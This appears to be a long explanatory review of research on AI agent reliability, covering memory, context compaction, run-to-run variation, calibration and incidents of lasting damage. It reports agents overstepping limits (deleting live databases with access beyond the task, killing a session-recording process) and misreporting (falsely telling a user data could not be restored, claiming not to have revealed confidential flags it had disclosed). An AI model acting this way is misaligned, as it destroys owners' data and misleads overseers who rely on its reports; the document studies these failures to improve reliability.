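Khanal and colleagues gave agents a scratchpad, where they could write down facts they might otherwise lose, and found that it did not improve any of the ten models' partial-credit scores on long and very long tasks. The agent could save a note at any step, and the harness inserted all the notes into the general instructions from then on. Compared with a plain harness, scores fell by about 0.05 on average, with Kimi K2.5 dropping from 0.85 to 0.71 and Mistral 24B from 0.71 to 0.58. The paper classes six models as hurt and four as unaffected, but two of the six lost only 0.03, the same as DeepSeek V3, which it classes as unaffected.

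This is decent evidence against adding a simple scratchpad to a run that fits in the context window, but weak evidence about memory in general. The plain harness already gave the model its conversation history at every step, so the notes mostly repeated what was in context. Writing them used up steps, and the harness stopped each run after 70 (the paper gives 50 elsewhere). The repeated notes also counted towards the harness's limit on input tokens. A fair test of memory needs runs too long for the context window, some with notes and others with only summaries, and enough steps for both the note-taking and the task.

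Khanal and colleagues also tried to detect when an agent stops working coherently, which they call a meltdown. They measured how varied its last five tool calls were, using entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of those calls that used tool i. They flagged a meltdown when H was above 1.711 bits and higher than it had been five steps earlier. With only five calls, the threshold has a simple meaning:

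| Last five tool calls | Entropy | Above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The same tool five times | 0 bits | No |
| Three tools, used twice, twice and once | 1.52 bits | No |
| Four tools, one of them used twice | 1.92 bits | Yes |
| Five different tools | 2.32 bits | Yes |

So the method flags an agent for using at least four different tools in five calls. It could flag an agent that is working well, such as one that lists a folder, reads a file, searches the web and writes up the answer. It would never flag an agent stuck calling the same tool over and over, although the paper counts such loops as meltdowns.

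This probably explains a result that Khanal and colleagues call a paradox. The two models with the best scores on very long tasks, MiniMax M2.5 (13%) and DeepSeek V3 (19%), had the highest meltdown rates, while several weaker models had none. They suggest that stronger models try more ambitious strategies, which sometimes get out of control. A simpler explanation is that stronger models use more tools.

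### Keeping rules and progress through a long run

The easiest remedy is for the harness to repeat the important rules at every step, next to the latest result. Chen tested a version in which the harness copies the rules before each compaction and puts them back afterwards. Violations fell to zero for all seven models, and the method added about 47 tokens. The inbox experiment suggests that this won't always be enough, since agents still made deletions in 13% of sessions when reminded once after compaction. The reminder should restate the goal as well as the rule, for example "suggest deletions, and delete nothing until the user approves", so that it corrects any summary that has changed the task.

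It's better still to keep rules out of the text that the harness summarizes. In another of Chen's tests, compaction caused no extra violations when a rule was in the system message, the general instructions that many harnesses preserve unchanged. Violations rose by 50 percentage points when the same rule was in a user's message and by 45 when it was a memory entry. The memory result seems to contradict Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, which explains that rules in OpenClaw's memory file survive compaction, but their survival depends on whether the harness reloads the file after each compaction. If the agent reads the file only once, at the start, its contents become part of the history and the next summary can omit them.

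Users also add rules during a run, but the harness doesn't automatically add these to the system message. Wang, Zhang and colleagues had a small model extract rules from each user message into a separate list, which the harness attached to every summary. The list captured 90% to 95% of the rules. When a model had to choose between two options, it chose the one the rules permitted about 95% of the time with the list and 54% without it. The harness also needs a way to remove or update rules on such a list. Once Yue had approved some deletions, "don't act until I tell you to" would have needed an update, or the agent would have had to choose between her approval and the list.

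The harness can also shorten the record without changing what the user wrote, by replacing old tool results, usually the bulkiest part of a long run, with a short placeholder. Salle and colleagues cite a study by Lindenbauer and colleagues in which agents using this method solved as many coding tasks as agents using summaries, at lower cost, and the original request stayed in view. They also cite Anthropic's report that clearing old tool results improved performance on an internal search test by 29%, though this is the company's own figure for its own product.

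For facts and progress, the agent can keep a file that records what it has done and what remains. Salle and colleagues think files are the main reason compaction lowered task scores so little in their tests, because agents could reread their own work. But saving the complete history to a file before each compaction gave no measurable benefit, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on one benchmark fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. A short file that the harness loads automatically will probably work better than a complete one that the agent has to remember to open.

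The file should also separate what the agent tried from what it confirmed. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that operates ordinary computer programs and makes this distinction in its summaries. The summaries list goals, constraints, decisions, failed work and open items, and they treat an export command and a saved file that the agent has seen as different kinds of evidence. If the agent has only sent the command, it should record "sent the export command" rather than "exported the report", which may be false and which the agent would then rely on in every later session.

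The most thorough remedy is to replace one long run with several short ones:

1. The harness opens a new session with the original brief, word for word, and any rules that the user has added since.
2. It loads the progress file from the previous session.
3. The agent compares the file with the real state of the work, for example by counting the emails in the archive, and corrects the file if they disagree.
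4. It completes one piece of the job, checks the result and updates the file, and then the harness closes the session.

With this design, the agent never goes more than one session without rereading the rule. If the 500-step job were split into ten sessions of 50 steps, each session would end well before the context window was full, so the brief would never need summarizing.

Errors can also build up across fresh sessions. In the document-editing tests by Laban and colleagues, every edit started a new session, but errors still accumulated because the models passed on damaged files. The third step is meant to catch such errors, but it works only if the agent can check the work against something other than its own notes. There is also little direct evidence that short sessions work better than compaction. Khanal and colleagues recommend saving the state and restarting when an agent breaks down,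 but they haven't tried it. Salle and colleagues leave to future work a comparison between compaction and splitting the work among agents with fresh contexts. For now, the case for written handovers depends mostly on the strong evidence that summaries lose rules, and on a harness's ability to copy a brief word for word.

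## Why the same agent behaves differently from one run to the next

Giving every session the same brief, word for word, doesn't guarantee the same result. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) analysed recorded runs from Toolathlon, a benchmark of tasks in everyday and professional software, each taking about 20 rounds of tool calls. Twenty-two models had each attempted 108 tasks three times under identical conditions. Of the 2,286 combinations of model and task with three recorded runs, 12.5% succeeded every time, 65.0% failed every time and 22.5% had mixed results. So in 64% of the combinations where the model succeeded at least once, it also failed at least once.

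### Sources of variation

Much of the variation comes from chance. A model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software running it picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely one. If an agent has a 95% chance of choosing its usual tool at each of 20 steps, it chooses the usual tool at every step in only about 36% of runs.

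At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most likely token, but runs can still differ. Computers round the result of each calculation, so the order of additions matters. For example, if a computer keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A server handles many customers' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order in which it adds numbers. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the software picks, and the model then continues from different text.

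Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever they could and ran each task five times. None of their 15 models had the same outcome on all five runs of every task. They attribute the differences to rounding, server load and the scheduling of calculations. Those causes can't be the whole explanation, because the reasoning models ran at their default temperature, which users can't change.

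The world can also change between runs. A web search may return different pages on Tuesday than on Monday, or a colleague may edit a file. If a slow search times out, a careful agent tries again, but a careless one may record that there were no results. Rabanser and colleagues injected tool faults with a probability of 0.2, and most models lost almost no accuracy. But those faults were problems such as failed logins and broken calls, whereas an outdated page that loads normally gives the agent no sign that anything is wrong.

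Rewording the request did more harm. The researchers had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of every task. The most sensitive agent kept 76% of its accuracy and the least sensitive kept 96%, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the study's current results. Some of the paraphrases may have changed the meaning slightly, but that also happens when people reword their own requests.

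The agent may also change. Providers update their models, and developers often change a coding agent's built-in instructions without documenting why. Small faults in a harness can have large effects. In a harness that Princeton used, a missing import (a line that loads a code library) made agents fail every task involving an Excel file. Repeating a task won't reveal a fault like this, because the agent fails every time. It's better to record the model and harness versions with every run, and to repeat a fixed set of tasks at regular intervals so that a change in the results stands out.

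### How two runs come apart

Lee describes two runs in which the model GLM-4.6 had to create a project milestone on the code-hosting site GitHub. Both runs made the same choices for the first five steps. The successful run finished the task with its sixth step. The failed run fetched a web page at that step, then made 32 more calls to tools that successful runs rarely used, and ended without writing the file that the task required.

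To test whether this is typical, Lee listed the tools used in more than half of the successful runs on each task. Lee then scored each run by dividing the number of tools it shared with the list by the number of different tools in the run and the list combined. If the list has three tools and a run uses those three plus two others, it scores 3/5, or 0.6. When scoring a model, Lee compiled the list without runs from that model's family, so that the model's own successes couldn't set the standard for judging it.

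Among the combinations with mixed results, successful runs scored 0.06 higher on average than failed runs of the same model on the same task, a small but statistically clear difference. In about 40% of these combinations, however, the successful runs matched the list no better than the failed ones.

Lee concludes that runs diverge gradually and that an early mistake doesn't decide the outcome. The first tool an agent chose didn't predict success, and the gap between successful and failed runs became statistically distinguishable from zero only three quarters of the way through. A call to an unusual tool also made the next call 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual, from a baseline of 18.1%.

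These results don't rule out early wrong turns. The score counts only the names of tools, so an agent that reads the wrong file scores the same as one that reads the right file. In the website run from the section on first mistakes, the decisive error was a failed command at step 2, which a list of tool names would not have shown. The score is also uninformative early in a run, because even a successful run hasn't yet used the tools that finish the job. The late gap may partly be a result of failure, since an agent that fails before saving its work never calls the tool for saving. The 22.7 points may not all reflect drift either, since an agent that uses one unusual tool to page through a long document makes several unusual calls in a row without drifting.

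Lee also proposes a monitor that would check runs at the three-quarter mark and restart the third that match the list least closely. Lee estimates that this would raise those runs' success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. Nobody has tried it, and the estimate looks too high because it assumes that restarted runs would match the list as well as successful runs do. A restart is just another attempt, and attempts in this sample succeeded 49% of the time. Also, 44.9% of the runs the monitor stopped would have succeeded without a restart.

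Song and Cai (2027), in *World Model Science*, describe agents in the language of chaos theory, which studies how small differences grow into large ones. At each step, they compare the state of the world implied by an agent's record with the true state, and they call a stretch of consecutive steps with a large error an avalanche. They report "power-law behavior", "weak chaos" and signs of self-organized criticality. A growing sandpile is an example of such criticality, because it reaches, without outside adjustment, a state where one more grain can set off a slide of any size.

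The data support only the more modest claim that errors come in clusters, which can be long. Avalanche sizes fitted a lognormal curve or a cut-off power law better than a pure power law. A simple model in which one error makes another more likely explained part of the clustering. The largest avalanches grew with the length of the run, but this would happen with any agent that made an error and didn't recover. Collapse was highly predictable when the researchers injected stress, but that doesn't show that agents reach a critical state on their own. Naturally occurring stress predicted later failure only weakly, about as well as task difficulty did. Song and Cai conclude that the evidence doesn't support a universal or sharply defined critical regime. Describing the agents as chaotic or critical adds little to saying that their errors cluster.

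### The chance that every attempt succeeds

If an agent does the same job every night, its owner needs it to succeed every time. The measure for this is pass^k, the chance that all of k attempts succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass^k = p^k.

If an agent succeeds on 90% of attempts, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9⁸, or 43%. The similarly named pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which is over 99.999% for the same eight attempts. Pass@k is useful when someone can pick out the good attempt, for example by running a program's tests. It is of little use for an agent that issues refunds, because a wrong refund goes out before anyone can reject it.

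An average success rate isn't enough to work out pass^k. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of attempts across many jobs. If every job has a 90% success rate, it completes 43% of them eight times out of eight. If it always succeeds at nine jobs in ten and always fails at the tenth, the figure is 90%. Lee's results for five of the models show how much this matters:

| Model | One attempt | At least one of three | All three | All three if every task had the average rate |
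|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43.5% | 57.4% | 30.6% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36.4% | 48.1% | 23.1% | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek 3.2, thinking | 35.2% | 54.6% | 16.7% | 4.4% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 18.9% | 33.0% | 5.7% | 0.7% |
| o3 | 18.6% | 26.8% | 10.3% | 0.6% |

All five models completed far more tasks in all three attempts than their average success rates would suggest, because each had some tasks that it nearly always completed. DeepSeek and Gemini had almost the same success rate on single attempts, but Gemini completed over a third more tasks in all three attempts. The models are about a year old, so newer ones probably have higher success rates, but the gap between single-attempt and three-out-of-three success is likely to remain wherever a model is reliable at some tasks and unreliable at others.

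The formula also assumes that attempts are independent. If a website is down for an hour, all the attempts in that hour may fail together. As with clustered errors within a run, clustered failures make an unbroken series of successes more likely but also make the bad days worse.

### Four dimensions and twelve metrics

Rabanser and colleagues made the broadest measurement of these differences so far. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. They used 165 questions from GAIA, which require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning, and 26 simulated airline customer-service cases from τ-bench, after excluding 24 that contained errors. Besides the five ordinary runs of each task, they ran the tasks with rewordings, tool faults and changes such as renamed or reordered data fields.

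They divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and measure these with twelve metrics. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The last two columns below come from the scores for 15 agents on Princeton's tracker.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether runs of a task end the same way | 0.55–0.87 | 0.70 |
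| | Choice of actions | Whether runs use a similar mix of actions | 0.77–0.90 | 0.84 |
| | Order of actions | Whether runs take them in a similar order | 0.58–0.78 | 0.71 |
| | Resources | How steady cost, time and number of calls are | 0.68–0.81 | 0.74 |
| Robustness | Faults | Share of accuracy kept when tools fail | 0.81–1.00 | 1.00 |
| | Environment | Share kept when data formats change | 0.82–1.00 | 0.96 |
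| | Wording | Share kept when requests are reworded | 0.76–0.96 | 0.87 |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate | 0.36–0.93 | 0.74 |
| | Discrimination | Whether successes get higher confidence than failures | 0.54–0.75 | 0.65 |
| | Brier score | Both of these together | 0.43–0.84 | 0.74 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rule | 0.67–0.99 | 0.94 |
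| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of broken rules | 0.39–0.88 | 0.47 |

Agents choose similar actions from run to run, but the order varies more. The order matters to anyone auditing or undoing the work, because a refund issued before an identity check isn't the same as one issued after. The tracker's median harm score of 0.47 means a typical broken rule was of about medium severity, although the paper describes the scores as generally high. On τ-bench, the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds.

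The outcome score averages (2p − 1)² over the tasks, as described in the first section. Suppose an agent succeeds in five out of five runs on one task, four on a second and three on a third. The tasks score 1, 0.36 and 0.04, and the average is 0.47. An earlier version of the formula scored any task with mixed results as zero, until readers pointed out the mistake.

Even the corrected formula gives agents scores that are too high when there are only five runs. An agent that succeeded or failed at random, like a coin flip, would sometimes get the same result all five times by luck, and its expected score is 0.20, not zero. More generally, the expected score is 0.8 times the true value plus 0.2. Correcting for this would lower the worst outcome score on the tracker from 0.55 to about 0.44 and the best from 0.87 to about 0.84.

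Princeton reports that reliability has improved much less than accuracy. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors, although all the newly added models were noticeably more accurate. On τ-bench, reliability rose slightly.

How far reliability appears to lag behind accuracy depends on the scale. The least accurate agent on the tracker succeeds on 16.7% of tasks and has an overall reliability of 0.69, while the most reliable one succeeds on 74.6% and scores 0.87. The rise in reliability looks small next to the rise in accuracy, but reliability scores have little room to rise because nearly every agent scores above 0.8 for robustness to faults. The second agent's shortfall from perfect reliability is 58% smaller than the first's, and its failure rate is 70% lower, so reliability still improved less, but not by a huge margin.

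### Whether the scores are independent of accuracy

Outcome consistency can't be strictly independent of raw accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics that way. An agent that always succeeds or always fails is perfectly consistent by definition. For any average success rate a, outcome consistency is at least (2a − 1)². An agent that succeeds 95% of the time therefore scores at least 0.81, however its failures are distributed, and one that succeeds 80% of the time scores at least 0.36. The whole range from 0 to 1 is possible only at a 50% success rate.

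On the tracker, the agent with 16.7% accuracy has an outcome consistency of 0.80, mostly because it keeps failing the same tasks, while one with 50.3% accuracy has the lowest score, 0.55. Smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs. Consistent failure may also help explain the result, because a small model that can't do a task at all gets a perfect outcome consistency score for it.

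Across the 15 agents, overall reliability has a correlation of 0.92 with accuracy. Nearly all of that comes from predictability, whose correlation with accuracy is 0.93, compared with 0.43 for outcome consistency and about 0.3 for robustness. A buyer who already knows an agent's success rate therefore learns little from its overall reliability score and more from its separate scores for consistency and robustness.

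Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfect agent would be perfectly consistent, but argue that current agents are far from perfect and that equally accurate ones can differ in consistency. They're right that equally accurate agents can differ. Two agents in the tracker have accuracies of 50.3% and 49.9%, but their outcome consistency scores are 0.55 and 0.67. An owner could more easily learn which jobs not to give the second agent.

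### What an agent's confidence is worth

An owner could use an agent's stated confidence to decide which runs to check. The Brier score, defined in the first section as 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, measures how useful that confidence is. Suppose an agent does four tasks with confidences of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and only the third fails. The squared gaps are 0.01, 0.01, 0.64 and 0.16, so the score is 1 − 0.82/4, or 0.795. If the agent had stated its actual success rate, 0.75, every time, it would have scored 0.8125, so its separate estimates for each task were less useful than the overall rate alone.

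An agent that always gives its average success rate, a, as its confidence gets a Brier score of 1 − a(1 − a). Only three of the 15 agents on the tracker scored better than they would have this way. The agent with 16.7% accuracy scored 0.43 because it was badly overconfident. If it had always said "17%", it would have scored 0.86, which is better than any agent's actual score. A developer who has measured an agent's success rate on similar tasks should therefore usually trust that rate over the agent's own estimate.

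Recent models are better calibrated, meaning that their confidence is closer to their success rate on average. But they aren't clearly better at telling their successes from their failures. The discrimination score measures this as the chance that an agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5, and the median agent scores 0.65. On GAIA, some of the newest models scored lower than older ones. If a company checked only the runs in which a typical agent reported low confidence, it would miss many of the failures.

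### From short tasks to day-long runs

Both benchmarks consist of fairly short tasks, and Rabanser and colleagues call them a narrow slice of what agents do. A day-long run has sources of variation that a customer-service case lacks. The harness may summarize the record several times, and two summaries of the same record can keep different rules. Files and websites also have more time to change. The tests on each benchmark used only one harness, so the scores may not carry over to products such as Claude Code.

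As GAIA questions got harder, most models varied more from run to run in how much time and money they used. Outcomes became more consistent for some models and less consistent for others, which would happen if some began to fail reliably and others became erratic. In Lee's data, using tools outside the usual set mattered less on longer tasks, perhaps because the agent had more time to recover.

METR's tasks are longer. In the estimate mentioned earlier, the 50% horizon for four successes out of four is about 2.3 times shorter than for a single attempt. If that holds, an agent that completes eight-hour tasks half the time would have the same odds of succeeding four times in a row on a task of about three and a half hours. None of these studies repeated day-long runs often enough to measure their consistency directly.

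### Whether longer runs fail more randomly

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether agents' errors become more random or more systematic as tasks get longer and models get larger. They split the error on each question into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. One study uses the term "error-incoherence" for the share of the error that comes from variance. It tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science and general-knowledge questions, software bugs to fix and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each.

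In coding, error-incoherence over many tests is roughly the chance that retrying would pass a test that the first attempt failed. Suppose a model's fix passes a certain test in 30% of attempts. The average error is 0.7, the squared bias is 0.49 and the variance is 0.21. Error-incoherence is variance's share of the error, so here it is 30%, the same as the pass rate.

Errors became more random as models reasoned for longer or took more actions, partly because harder questions take longer. But even among attempts at the same question, errors were more random in the longer half of the attempts, although accuracy was similar in both halves.

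The length of a run probably doesn't itself cause the variation. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If more steps added randomness on their own, it should have risen. More likely, a model that is unsure of its approach both takes longer and gives more varied answers. If so, an unusually long run is a warning sign, but cutting it short wouldn't make it more reliable.

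The results for model size are mixed. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were less random on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the random share of error stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Total error shrinks as models grow, so the random share can rise even when there is less randomness. If a model's error falls from 40 to 20 points and the random part falls from 10 to 8, the random share rises from 25% to 40%. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a step-by-step optimization procedure, and found that bias fell faster than variance as the models got larger.

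They suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI steadily pursuing a wrong goal. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that the paper switches between its technical definition of incoherence and the everyday meaning, and that its conclusions about future alignment don't follow from the experiments. The coding measure supports the first objection. By that measure, a model that passes a test 99 times in 100 is almost completely incoherent, while one that fails in the same confused way every time is perfectly coherent.

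Another reply, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, argues that the results also fit an explanation that has nothing to do with the models tested. A third, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, accepts the main finding but says that incoherence groups together at least three kinds of failure with different causes and fixes. These objections weaken the forecast more than they weaken the finding that longer attempts contain more random errors. That finding, however, comes from tests of last year's models, mostly on questions with a single right answer.

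A systematic error, too, can come from a misunderstanding rather than a wrong goal. If an agent misreads "old customers" the same way in every run, one test is enough to expose the error. A random error may not appear in that test, but averaging over repeated attempts can reduce it. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers over up to 32 attempts, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts, while bias stayed the same. They point out that averaging is usually impractical for an agent acting in the world, because it can't return to the starting state before each attempt.

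## How an agent's mistake becomes lasting damage

An agent that acts in the world can't go back to its starting state, but most of its mistakes still do little lasting harm. If it puts a wrong figure in a draft, someone can correct the draft. Lasting damage usually requires five things at once:

1. The agent believes something false, for example that a folder contains only temporary files.
2. It has a tool that can act on that belief, such as a command line.
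3. Its permissions go beyond the task, so the command also works on files it had no reason to touch.
4. Nobody can undo the effect at an acceptable cost.
5. Nobody can step in before the effect happens.

If any of these is missing, the mistake will probably do little damage. The third has the most exceptions, because an agent whose job is to delete old records needs permission to delete and can still delete the wrong ones.

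The agent's beliefs change from run to run, but people usually set up the other four conditions in advance, and these can stay the same for months. A company can therefore use an agent in a dangerous setup for a long time without trouble, until the agent makes the wrong guess.

### Probability times severity

Engineers usually calculate risk the way Rabanser and colleagues did for their safety score, by multiplying probability by severity, and then add up everything that can go wrong:

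risk = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + …,

where p is the chance of an outcome in one run and s is its cost. Suppose one agent makes a mess in one run in ten, and each mess costs $100 to clean up. Another agent destroys a database in one run in 100,000, at a cost of $1 million. Both have an expected cost of $10 per run.

A test of 1,000 runs would estimate the first agent's average cost accurately, because that agent would make about 100 messes. The second agent's true average cost is $10 per run, but the test could not produce an estimate close to that. There is a 99% chance that the agent would cause no loss during the test, which would put its average cost at zero. If it did destroy a database, the average would come out at $1,000 per run or more.

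Even a correct average doesn't show how the losses are distributed, which matters to the owner. Over 100,000 runs, the first agent costs about $1 million in 10,000 small losses, which a company can predict and budget for. Over the same number of runs, the second has a 37% chance of costing nothing and a 26% chance of destroying two or more databases.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database. Most of the details come from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post on X by the company's founder, Jer Crane.

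The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate setup for testing changes, when it found that some login details didn't match. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, and that volume held the live database.

To delete the volume, the agent needed an access token, which works like a password for software. It found one in a file that had nothing to do with its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave full access to the account, including the power to delete volumes.

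The agent sent Railway a single request, and Railway's system deleted the volume and its backups without asking for confirmation. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds, so nobody could have stepped in. The most recent backup he could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars that the rental companies had no record of, and Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

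Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, confirms the request, the token and its account-wide access. Abdelwahab adds that users had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through Railway's website, while a deletion request sent by software took effect immediately. Railway already knew about this difference. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on its support forum, a customer asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, and an employee replied that such deletions were permanent.

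Railway recovered the PocketOS data from its offsite disaster backups. Crane announced the recovery on 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), and Abdelwahab says the customer got everything back. The recovery came after three days, too late to help the rental companies on Saturday. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to requests from software.

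The rescue also depended on how the data was deleted. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a later thread on the same forum, a customer who had deleted data from inside a database asked for the same help. The customer was told that the incidents were "two very different scenarios", because Railway's safeguards covered the deletion of a whole volume.

### Conflicting accounts and the agent's "confession"

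Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about some of the causes. Crane writes that every Railway token had full access, while Abdelwahab says Railway offered narrower tokens but didn't make the choice obvious. Crane says Railway stored the backups on the volume itself, while Abdelwahab says the request also deleted the backups, which made them look unavailable. Both have interests to protect, since Crane had contacted lawyers and Railway sells hosting to people who use agents. The facts they agree on are therefore the most reliable.

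Press reports differ mainly on the outcome. Techzine reported that PocketOS couldn't fully recover several months of data, and The Indian Express's *No warning, no confirmation* described a partial restoration with significant gaps. Both accounts match Crane's post, which he wrote before Railway recovered the data.

Many headlines focused on the agent's "confession". When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had violated every principle it was given. This reply is weak evidence about the cause, because the model can't remember deciding to delete anything and wrote a plausible explanation based on the record of the run and Crane's question. The explanation may well be right, but the reasoning the agent wrote before the deletion would be better evidence, and Crane doesn't quote it.

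The confession also doesn't show that the agent broke an explicit ban. The rule the agent quoted forbids destructive "git commands" unless the user asks for them. Deleting cloud storage is arguably worse, as the agent wrote, but the quoted rule doesn't mention it.

### Other reported deletions

In July 2025, Replit's system let an agent that was developing software change the live database without needing to find a password. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, although the user, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, had ordered a freeze on all changes.

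The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded. If he had believed this second false statement, a recoverable loss could have become permanent. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones. The cause remains unconfirmed, because the explanation that the agent "panicked" comes from the agent itself.

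A developer named Grigorev deliberately let Claude Code run Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud infrastructure. Claude Code deleted his live setup, including 2.5 years of records and the database snapshots he was relying on as backups. According to Tom's Hardware, Amazon's support staff helped him restore the data within about a day. Grigorev wrote in his review of the incident that he had relied on the agent too much, and he now runs destructive commands himself. The case is fairly well documented, though mainly by Grigorev himself.

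In another case, from September 2026, a user told Claude Code to work on copies and leave the originals alone. The folder of copies contained links to the live files, and the agent's clean-up script followed some of them. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* reports that the script deleted 55,550 files, 48,218 of them live, in 103 seconds. At that rate, a user who stopped it after ten seconds would still have lost thousands of files. The script also destroyed the project's stored history, and the user had no proper remote copy. The only source for the incident is a Reddit post that has since disappeared.

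The least certain case is a Swedish television show, *The Challenge Sverige*, which lost the finished edit of a whole season weeks before its premiere on 22 November 2026. Unnamed sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that the production company had given an AI agent access to its server, and that the agent deleted the edit. The broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor" and a failed backup system. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* treats this as a denial that AI was responsible. Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* notes that TV4's program director didn't completely rule out that AI was responsible.

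Both explanations could be true, since giving an agent too much access is a human mistake. In any case, the failed backup made the loss so severe. The raw footage survived, but hundreds of people have to edit the season again, and it won't air until 2027.

Losses like these also happen without an agent. Google Cloud once deleted the infrastructure of an Australian investment fund, and copies in other regions didn't prevent the loss. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024) reports that a backup with another company saved the data. As in the PocketOS case, the deletion couldn't reach that backup.

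Model developers have similar problems with their own agents. In 2026, OpenAI restricted a model built for long tasks after it acted outside its instructions.

### Unsafe actions in successful runs

In all these cases, somebody noticed the damage. An agent can also do harm in a run that counts as a success. Rahman and colleagues looked for such harm in the 2,518 benchmark runs that they used to study first mistakes. An AI judge flagged 65 unsafe actions:

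| Property or type | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|
| Unnecessary for the task | 100% |
| Taken without acknowledging any risk | 97% |
| Irreversible | 75% |
| On a step that the human labels marked as correct | 54% |
| Overwriting files | 19 |
| Deleting data | 17 |
| Destroying databases | 13 |
| Killing processes or interfering with system controls | 12 |

In one run, the disk filled up while the agent was building a project, so it deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The agent then finished the project, and the benchmark scored the run as solved. In another solved run, an agent killed the process that was recording the agent's session.

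Such actions often don't count as mistakes in the step-by-step labels, because deleting somebody's experiment to free up space can help the agent finish its task.

One AI judge found irreversible, destructive actions in 3 of the solved runs, and another found them in 14. The published counts imply about 1,150 solved runs, so the rate is between 0.3% and 1.2%. If ordinary work had the same rate, an agent that successfully completed 200 jobs would have a 41% to 91% chance of having done such damage at least once.

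It's unclear how well these rates apply to ordinary work. The terminal tasks ran in sandboxes, where an agent may have reason to treat files as disposable. "Irreversible" here means that the same action could not be undone on a live system. The judge's definition of "unsafe" may also exclude deletions that the task required, which could partly explain the finding that every unsafe action was unnecessary.

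The audit looks unfinished, and the preprint still contains placeholders for some of its results. The paper describes a keyword search that picked out candidates for the judge to assess, but it also reports that a keyword search would have missed 77% of the flagged actions. The judge must have found many of them some other way, which the paper doesn't explain. The paper is good evidence that a passing score can hide serious harm, but weak evidence about how often this happens.

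### Leaks during ordinary office work

Leaks, like deletions, are hard to undo. A backup doesn't help once an agent has sent confidential information to the wrong person. The AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea tested this risk in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026). They wrote 12 everyday tasks, such as preparing for new employees, handling refunds and booking flights. None involved an attacker or a harmful request.

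Each institute built its own version of the test environment and ran three unnamed models ten times on every task, for a total of 720 runs. An AI judge read the full record of each run and checked it against a list of yes-or-no criteria. In one task, the agent had to send a meeting summary to another company without revealing that its own company was considering suing it.

The share of runs that were both fully correct and fully safe ranged from 15.0% to 58.3%, depending on the model, the environment and the set of tasks. Across all the runs that finished within the limits, it was about 27%. But the agents met 74% to 94% of the individual correctness criteria and 80% to 100% of the safety criteria, so many runs failed on only one or two points.

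Agents sometimes completed a task correctly but handled the data unsafely. In one task, a pushy customer asked about a delayed laptop and pressed the agent for the supplier's name and prices, which were confidential. In Singapore's environment, two of the three models met every correctness criterion in all ten runs but broke at least one safety criterion every time. The third met slightly fewer correctness criteria but never broke a safety criterion.

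Some agents broke rules they had already acknowledged. In a refund task, one agent noted that it mustn't tell the customer about the internal risk flags on their account. It then included the flags in a message to the customer and later reported that it hadn't revealed them.

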